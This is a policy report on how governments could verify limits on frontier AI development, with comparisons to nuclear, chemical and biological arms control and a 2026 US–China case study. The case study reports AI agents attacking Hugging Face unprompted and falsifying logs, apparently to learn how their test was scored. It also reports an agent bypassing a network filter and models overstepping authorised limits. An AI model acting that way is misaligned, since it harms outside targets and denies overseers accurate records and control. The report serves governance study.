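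Public information about where AI chips are and who owns them has large gaps. Epoch AI has located the data centres that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, and intelligence agencies can also use informants and intercepted communications. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, though an inspector who knows a chip's owner may still not know which building to visit. Epoch attributes another 1.1 million chips to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

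The number of chips needed to cheat is tiny compared with these gaps. A cluster of 10,000 chips would use about one in every 2,000 of the world's frontier chips, so an inventory that was 99.9% complete could still miss enough for two forbidden clusters.

New chips are easier to track because so few companies make them. TSMC produces almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, provided they could also enter China's chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work with current technology, with a halt to production as the last resort.

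If tracking new chips did work, a secret cluster would have to use chips made before the agreement. Most of those would enter the system through declarations at the start. Owners of smuggled chips would have to admit to having them, so an agreement would presumably need some kind of amnesty. Otherwise, owners would have the most reason to leave out the chips with the least reliable records.

### Research that needs few chips

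A limit on training compute doesn't stop researchers from finding ways to do more with the same compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could verify a ban on some of this research, but doesn't settle what the ban should cover.

Developing better AI algorithms may require very little equipment. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than 8 H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

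The later stages of research are easier to detect because they require more chips. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need to run large experiments to find out which are worth using. Fairly few people have the right expertise, probably thousands or tens of thousands, so inspectors could focus on them and their employers without monitoring every programmer in the world.

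Scher lists 28 measures. Eight target secret projects, twelve apply to declared organisations such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and five check the use of declared chips. The other three are meant to limit the development or spread of dangerous models and knowledge. They make violations harder but aren't verification in the usual sense.

Scher relies most on whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering to detect secret projects. Governments could reward whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by paying them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. That programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who exposed a secret state project would take a much greater risk, so Scher suggests offering asylum to both the whistleblower and their family.

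For declared organisations, he favours automated code review. An AI system could report that a program contains a forbidden training method without showing the inspector the rest of the code. The inspector would need to know that the review ran whenever it should and that nobody could trick or sabotage the AI system.

Another proposal relies on a secret laboratory's need for compute. If researchers make a discovery on a few hidden chips, they may want to use it on a large declared cluster. Inspectors could require every large training run to be reviewed for unfamiliar methods, which would either expose the discovery or keep it off the biggest clusters. The review would be much less effective if the country also had a large hidden cluster, so even verifying research depends partly on finding chips.

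Whistleblower channels, interviews and signed statements from several employees would be easy to introduce, but most methods for checking what chips are doing need more development. Scher informally estimates that a ban would reduce frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level, partly because companies and investors usually obey the law, though he calls this figure speculative. It also hardly applies to a government that secretly breaks the agreement, because that government would protect its researchers from the law.

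Automating AI research could weaken the best of these methods. Once AI systems can do most of the research, a secret project will need chips but few human experts, so fewer people will be able to report it. An agreement made while AI research still depends on people would be easier to verify than one made later.

Scher warns that employee-monitoring software and international search warrants could also help a government suppress legitimate research or persecute its critics. He considers whistleblower programmes much less open to abuse. Some countries may reasonably reject the more intrusive measures even if they would work.

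### Divided training runs and released models

Developers can divide a training run among several sites, which makes each site smaller and harder to find. Ansari notes that workload classification also becomes less accurate when training is distributed across providers. Slow connections between distant sites make such training less efficient, but better methods would reduce this loss. Scher therefore gives decentralised training as an example of research that an agreement might restrict to protect its verification system.

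Open-weight models that people have already downloaded are even harder to control, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. If the model can do useful AI research, a secret project can run it on unmonitored hardware.

An agreement could require monitored chips to run only approved models. Scher compares this to digital rights management, which has a poor record of stopping people from copying films and music. Regulators would also struggle to decide which models to approve, because nobody can currently prove that a model is incapable of dangerous research. The rule would not cover chips outside the monitoring system, so each release of a more capable open-weight model permanently reduces what a later agreement could control.

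### How soon the tools could be ready

Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most necessary for verifying a treaty are the least mature. Counting operations on the chip would be the most direct way to check a compute limit. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain suitable counters, but these were designed for debugging and aren't secure enough to use against a determined cheat. Special security circuits could take up less than 1% of the chip's area, but no working prototype exists.

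Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to enter use. That makes 5.5 to 8 years in total, while the pause in Gan's main example lasts less than 19 months. Countries that waited for an agreement before developing these chips would get them far too late. Ansari also expects chipmaking to become less concentrated over a similar period, which would make it harder to get the mechanisms into every chip.

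The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic. A summary by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which contributed to the report, says that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The report reaches this conclusion despite pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because some agreements would work with existing chips and inspectors who can enter a building can often do without the missing technology. Where a government refuses to let inspectors in, verification has to wait for better devices.

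Researchers and companies are paying more attention to how AI development could be monitored. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop that covered cryptographic proofs, repeated computations and physical sensors (*AViD Workshop 2026*). In July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. This attention makes funding more likely, but the tools still need testing by people trying hard to defeat them.

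Such tests would also make the models of a pause more useful. Gan's calculation of how much monitoring would deter a breakout requires a monthly chance of detection. Nobody can get that number from ratings such as "high" and "near-term", or from a prototype tested only with cooperative owners.

As a cruder fallback, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that operators switch off chips whose activity inspectors can't verify, with continuous checks that the chips stay off. This requires much less new technology and reveals almost nothing about a country's models. But it is very expensive because the owner loses all the legitimate work those chips could have done, so both countries would have a strong reason to pay for better tools.

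## Evidence from earlier agreements between rivals

Rival countries have inspected each other's missiles, nuclear plants and chemical factories. The record shows what governments have been willing to reveal, how some cheated, and what happened once others found out.

### START and the counting of missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in 1991. It limited each country to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, and to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how each country checked that the other was complying. Each gave the other a list of where its weapons were, then checked the list it received using satellites and a yearly quota of inspections. Inspectors mostly took counts and measurements. Even a false list was useful, because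 inspecting a single base could show that it was false.

Both countries also had to make their weapons easier to check. Different types of missile had to look different, and neither side could interfere with the other's satellites or, with a few exceptions, encrypt data from its own test flights. Foreign monitors lived near a few missile factories and checked anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile, but had no right to enter the factories.

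Few experts believe either country kept far more long-range weapons than START allowed. The most serious accusation concerned the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Inspections under that treaty ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, since it found the missile, but the discovery did not make Russia give the missile up.

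A country can also end verification while the monitoring equipment still works. The later New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*. The treaty expired in February 2026. An AI agreement that relied entirely on inspectors would leave both countries unable to check compliance if either sent the inspectors home.

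### Nuclear safeguards and Iraq's secret programme

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promise never to build nuclear weapons. They declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors measure it and take samples. Inspectors typically return every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a country could turn the material into a bomb. Baker knows of no country that has tried to divert enough material for a weapon from a facility under full safeguards.

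Iraq built undeclared nuclear facilities next to buildings that inspectors visited. It nearly made a bomb, and other countries discovered this only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The nuclear safeguards covered almost only declared sites. According to experts Baker cites, the negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret plants and that governments would never accept inspectors with wider access. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under the same type of agreement.

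After the war, the IAEA began using powers it already had, such as testing surfaces for traces of uranium. It also negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit nearly any location in a country. Each country had to accept the protocol separately, so adoption has taken years, and many countries still haven't joined. An AI agreement should therefore give inspectors broad powers at the start, because adding them later may require every member's consent.

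Under the protocol, inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three sites in Iran. Other governments had tipped them off about at least some of the sites. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme while the protocol applied to it. One success is weak evidence that the protocol works reliably, because a system that missed half of all violators would still catch a single violator half the time.

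Inspectors have also caught cheating without stopping it. In the early 1990s they found that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Years of diplomacy failed, and North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans all chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversaw the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, completed in 2023. They also visit private factories, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) report in *Dual Use Deception* that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. Members can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but the inspected country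 may first put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators from the OPCW, the body that implements the convention, later concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin again in 2017, and member states suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. The proof of the violation came from the attacks. This is a discouraging precedent for AI, because the first use of a hidden system might be decisive.

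The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. It hid part of the programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

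One of the largest known violations of any arms treaty continued for well over a decade, and its extent became known only through an insider. The case supports Scher's emphasis on whistleblowers for detecting secret AI research. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheating while exposing American biodefence work and commercial secrets.

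### When inspection is a threat

That American objection illustrates a wider problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why countries spend so much on weapons when an agreement could leave both sides better off. They argue that fear of cheating is only part of the explanation, because a country could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. But inspectors who go anywhere also learn things that would help their own country win a war.

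Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring country would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. Suppose it takes 20 inspections a year to deter cheating. If 10 inspections would reveal enough to make an attack attractive, no number works. If an attack would become attractive only at 30, the two countries can agree on a number between 20 and 30. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results hold when both countries can arm.

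Iraq illustrates the problem. During the 1990s, UN inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had concealed his weapons programmes. That office also protected him, the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the inspectors. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

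Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. The powers failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had.

In the first round of INF talks, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, then realised it couldn't accept them itself. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

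Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but there are only a few, and the researchers chose them. The evidence for how severe the trade-off was also comes largely from what officials said, and a government that has decided it wants a treaty may start to describe inspections as safe. Soviet leaders reassessed the risk of INF inspections after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, so the change of leadership might explain both the reassessment and the treaty.

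Other work treats politics as a bigger obstacle than monitoring. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful agreements are impossible because Russia and China want to overturn the status quo that the United States defends. Coe and Vaynman would reply that even hostile countries save money by not arming, and that their intentions don't matter if monitoring is good enough. That reply is less convincing if one country expects to win the race outright. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the milder point that enforcement matters only once both sides are open to a deal.

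Supporters of an arms control agreement need not want it for the same reason. Maurer (2018) finds in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that successful agreements served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and national advantage. An AI agreement might attract some Americans because it reduces danger and others because it preserves their country's lead, but the second reason would make it harder to persuade China to accept it.

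### Ways around the trade-off

Countries can avoid the problem if they can monitor from outside. A network of about 300 sensor stations detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests without anyone entering the country. Satellites can detect large data centres, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing.

Inspectors who must enter a site can sometimes check one fact without learning other secrets. Under New START, they counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid the warheads' design. A proposed gateway that records fingerprints of an AI cluster's data follows the same principle.

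A neutral inspector could also check compliance and keep everything else secret. The IAEA's own history, published in 1998, reported no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970. The infiltration of the UN teams in Iraq shows why a government might still refuse inspection. China and the United States would each worry about who employed the inspectors and who could recruit them as spies.

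A fourth possibility is to change the thing being limited. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missiles in the SALT I agreements of 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, but in a later paper Vaynman and Volpe say a change in the rockets mattered more. By the 1970s, military missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets were larger and flew from well-known launch sites, so American analysts could easily tell them apart.

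For AI, this suggests that rules about where and how companies train models could matter as much as better sensors. If companies could do large training runs only at a few dedicated sites, inspectors would have less need to visit data centres that serve ordinary customers. But companies would lose flexibility, since they now move chips between training and serving customers as demand changes.

### The Montreal Protocol and countries outside an agreement

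An agreement can also fail because important countries never join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, partly addressed this problem by restricting trade with non-members. Members had to ban imports of these chemicals from non-members, and later exports to them. They also restricted trade in products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it followed the same rules.

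Each government put the limits into its own law, and its customs officers enforced them at the border. A country that stayed out could keep making the chemicals, but it lost customers and suppliers as more countries joined. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when joining and complying are in each country's interest.

Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. It's hard to know how much its trade measures contributed, because a fund also paid developing countries' costs, and chemical companies had found substitutes. Cheating still occurred. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen unexpectedly. Scientists used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

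Governments could copy the trade measures on CFCs by selling advanced chips, or access to them, only to countries that accept inspections. Ansari describes one such proposal, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This would probably work best on countries that host data centres but can't make advanced chips, such as Malaysia. It would have less effect on China, which makes some of its own and has already blocked purchases of American ones. A government might also give up far more trade to stay in the AI race than it would have to keep making CFCs, which no country expected to bring a decisive military advantage.

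### How well the comparisons fit AI

| What governments limited, or might limit | Can inspectors count it? | Civilian use | Speed of change | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | Yes, they are large and few | Space rockets, easy to tell apart by the 1970s | New types take years | Governments |
| Nuclear material | Yes, by weight and radiation | Power stations use the same technology | Slow | Governments and power companies |
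| Chemical weapons | Declared stocks, yes; potential production is harder | Many industrial ingredients | Slow | Armed forces, with ingredients in private industry |
| Biological weapons | Hardly, because organisms multiply | Medicine and vaccines | Fast | Armed forces, companies and universities |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Yes, by weight and in the air | Almost entirely civilian | Substitutes took years | Private companies |
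| AI chips | Yes, if inspectors can find them | The same chips serve ordinary customers | New generations every year or two | Mostly private companies |
| AI models and methods | No, people can copy them freely | The same model can do civilian and military work | Months | Mostly private companies |

AI chips therefore resemble nuclear material in some ways, while AI models and methods are closer to biological weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check, and that nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI system will cause harm. Baker is more optimistic, but only about rules for training runs that need very large numbers of specialised chips. The two views are compatible, because an inspector might be able to verify that a training run stayed below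 an agreed size without knowing whether the resulting model was safe.

Baker, who did most of his study as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, concludes that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying such rules would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. Governments would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and a limited verification system that they could expand quickly when politically feasible. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be no higher than what countries accept for nuclear safeguards. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, which is trivial compared with the cost of the chips.

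Private ownership of data centres need not prevent inspections, since nuclear inspectors already visit commercial power stations. Companies in countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put them at a disadvantage. To reassure them, the nuclear powers offered to open their own commercial plants to inspection too. The United States and China could make a similar offer to other countries whose data centres they want to inspect.

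The speed of AI progress is a more serious problem. A limit on training compute becomes too high as algorithms improve, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium, the IAEA's estimate of what a bomb requires, will be just as dangerous in 20 years. Inspections based on the IAEA's principle would also have to be frequent. The forbidden training run in the earlier example takes 29 days with 10,000 H100 chips, so even monthly visits could come too late.

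Starting small and expanding, as Baker advises, also takes time. SALT I relied on satellites, and START I added on-site inspections of long-range missiles 19 years later. The Additional Protocol came nearly 30 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the United States and China want an agreement before AI becomes much more capable, they would have to complete a similar process in a few years, which is an argument for starting with modest inspections now.

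### The agreements that nobody signed

Baker finds that the strongest verification system in each of three areas (non-proliferation, US–Soviet arms limits and nuclear test bans) has had no known major failure. This record makes verification look better than it is, because governments built these systems after weaker ones had failed or proved too limited, and successful cheating may never have come to light. Baker replies that countries usually want others to know about their nuclear weapons, because weapons deter only if the enemy knows they exist. But a country with a lead in AI might prefer to hide it.

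If Coe and Vaynman are right, countries reach agreements mainly where checking is easy or safe. The treaties in force would then be a biased sample that underrepresents cases where checking is hard or risky, so we can't apply the success rate of missile treaties to AI.

Vaynman and Volpe reduce this bias by studying 24 technologies, whether or not countries agreed to limit them. They ask how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When the uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely used, inspectors would need extensive access and would see many secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone". The five technologies they place in it are cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology. The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention,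 which has no means of verification. By the same criteria, AI appears to belong in the dead zone.

The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons may be a better guide to AI than START. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit these weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, so the Soviet Union wanted the talks to cover the American space shuttle. The United States insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much about American satellites. During the same years, the two countries agreed on inspections for missiles.

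Selection also affects what an agreement covers. The naval treaties between the world wars restrained battleship spending for over a decade, but the great powers kept competing in other weapons. An AI agreement that limits large training runs because inspectors can count chips might similarly lead countries to compete through better algorithms and smaller hidden clusters, where cheating is hardest to detect.

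## Case study of the United States and China in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), they compared views on the technology's risks, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. In late 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little more came of the talks before Biden left office. A year after the Geneva meeting, Tarun Chhabra, one of the American officials who had chaired it, testified for Anthropic in favour of chip controls.

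Trump and Xi resumed AI diplomacy in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Bessent wanted a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. By September, AI agents had attacked a company without being instructed to, which raised another concern.

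| Date in 2026 | AI companies and American rules | Dealings between the two governments |
|---|---|---|
| May | | Trump and Xi agree to launch an AI dialogue |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | |
| August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace | |
| 20 September | Another OpenAI agent gets round its network restrictions | Bessent proposes an alert system to Chinese officials |
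| By 25 September | OpenAI widens its pause | Trump and Xi agree on an incident channel |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | |
| 10 November | | Bessent describes the dialogue in a speech |
| 16 November | The Commerce Department restricts remote access to chips | |
| 19 November | | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 27 November | | Planned date of the next AI dialogue |

### The July attack and the company pauses

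Reuters, as cited by VOA, reported that nearly 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide it. METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, so at least one incident crossed a national border.

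OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack, which had begun on 11 July and which Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July. If the target had been Chinese, the Chinese government would have had over a week to wonder whether the United States was responsible.

OpenAI then paused some of its own work. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work in which its most capable models used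 tools. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

Anthropic found three intrusions by its own models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it says it halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It separately decided to postpone its next flagship training run by six weeks.

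On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step, and Altman promised OpenAI would match it. A company can let evaluators in without losing much ground to its competitors, so these commitments are weak evidence that either company would accept the other two steps.

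The White House accord of 29 September also leaves the pace of development to the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Like embedded evaluators, it could improve safety inside American companies without reassuring Beijing.

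### The September agreement

Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, the same day OpenAI's agent got past its network filter. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. This probably made agreement easier, but it also meant the United States could not offer chips in return for inspections.

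China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, and said it was part of the two countries' trade talks, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The US administration described the November talks as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Geneva talks could also be counted as the first, which makes three candidates in under three years.

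Trump and Xi endorsed the incident channel and the dialogue later that week in Washington. Trump claimed that Xi liked his preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The White House announcement gave no starting date for the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement also did not specify which incidents would justify an alert or what information each side would share.

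In prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to keep human judgment in command of the technology and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He proposed no limits on development and no inspections in the passages reported by The Straits Times and by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

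### Shenzhen

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department published its rule on renting chips abroad. The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury, which Bessent leads, was therefore responsible both for talking to China about AI risks and for part of the effort to slow China down.

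The talks may also have held back American regulation. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* cites reports that Trump had put off tougher chip limits, and quotes him saying it was unwise to insult China just before visiting. China's commerce ministry nevertheless threatened countermeasures against the limits the United States did introduce.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not take major military actions autonomously, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

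Such a commitment would reduce one danger without slowing AI development. But it would be very hard to verify, because an inspector would need to know how a country's commanders make decisions in a crisis. A human who approves an AI system's recommendation within seconds might satisfy the agreement while adding little judgment.

The wider summit produced no comparable AI commitment. APEC leaders adopted documents on trade, connectivity and innovation, according to Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026). Trump, Xi and Putin also held a three-way meeting and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The commitments Sputnik lists from their declaration cover nuclear weapons, the United Nations, energy and the International Criminal Court.

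The next round of the AI dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had set it for 27 November. On 24 November, after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. It is unclear whether the round took place. News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026), a 4 December account of US–China relations on AI, covers smuggling and export controls but does not mention it.

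### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and shut down a Chinese hospital. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the two governments would probably want to cover incidents such as an accidental attack on a hospital. A useful warning would reach Beijing only if several steps happened in sequence.

1. The company must notice the attack, connect it to its own agents and tell the government. A legal duty to report helps only once the company knows what happened.
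2. An agency must assess the report. It needs people who can read the logs and judge whether the agents are still active, and it needs enough access to check the company's account.
3. The agency must decide whether the incident meets a threshold that both countries understand in the same way.
4. Someone must contact a named counterpart who is available at any hour and can reach the hospital, the police or the country's leaders.
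5. The warning must contain enough detail to stop the damage without giving away the model's methods or an unrepaired security weakness.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted by VOA, says both countries would first need domestic systems that make large AI companies report serious incidents. Both have parts of such a system.

| What the channel needs | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
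| Companies that must report | No general federal duty for frontier AI. California has one, but it may not cover an attack that injures nobody | Cybersecurity rules require reports of serious incidents, but it is unclear whether they cover a developer whose agents attack someone abroad |
| An agency that can assess | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, but relies on voluntary access | The Cyberspace Administration can compel companies, but its AI reviews concentrate on content |
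| A shared threshold | None announced | None announced |
| A contact point | Bessent leads the talks, but no staff announced for the channel | He Lifeng leads the talks, but no staff announced for the channel |
| Protection of sensitive information | No agreed rules announced | No agreed rules announced |

The United States could fill its largest gap with a federal reporting law. China already has more power over its companies, so its larger gap may be independent technical assessment, though outsiders know less about what its agencies can do. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

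It is hard to settle which incidents should trigger an alert. Triolo suggests an alert whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it might also cover many trivial intrusions. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, which would mean fewer alerts but might exclude the Hugging Face attack. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI, but the victim may be unable to tell which has occurred in the first hours after an incident.

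On the Chinese side, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, says the November talks should define major risks and settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Consequences for failing to report would turn the channel into a commitment that someone has to verify. Without them, a government can keep an embarrassing incident secret.

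Even a perfect channel would reveal little about the race, because a warning that agents have escaped does not show how capable the next model is or whether anyone has stopped training it. The channel's main benefit is to make retaliation for an accident less likely, which is worth having and requires much less trust than a pause.

### What the governments say about slowing down

The Trump administration treats America's lead as protection. Bessent calls American AI companies "our shield against SI" (superintelligence) in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). If the lead keeps the country safe, slowing down makes it less safe unless China slows down at least as much. Bessent's argument is strongest for cyberattacks, where a better model can help defenders find weaknesses first, and much weaker for loss of control, because a country's own models are part of that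 danger.

He has other reasons to be wary of guardrails. In September he told a House committee that the administration wanted "the optimal growth rate" for AI and would not let large companies shape regulation to keep out competitors. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that he favoured more open models instead. More open models would limit the power of a few companies, but no later agreement could control the models already released.

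Trump's statements on AI regulation are inconsistent. At APEC he promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). Fox News reported that in the same week he said he and Xi both wanted regulations. He may have meant national rather than international rules, but these statements would do little to help a Chinese official predict American policy.

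China's government calls for joint governance of AI and says much less about the pace of AI development. Its foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and describes talks with Washington as part of a stable relationship, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Responding to an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning opposed "closed and exclusive" groups and called on all parties to promote both the development and the governance of AI, according to 曾's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

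None of these Chinese statements proposes slowing down. China's position suits a country that is behind, since a UN process would give it more influence than an American-led one, and unrestricted trade would give it more chips. Its concern about safety may still be sincere. China already reviews chatbots before public release, and according to A News it has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data.

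Abiri suggests in Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This may be a good place to start, because Bessent has already mentioned sharing test methods, and neither country would have to reveal its unreleased models. But rules about release would not cover the internal use of new models, and the July attack happened during a test.

### What the public thinks

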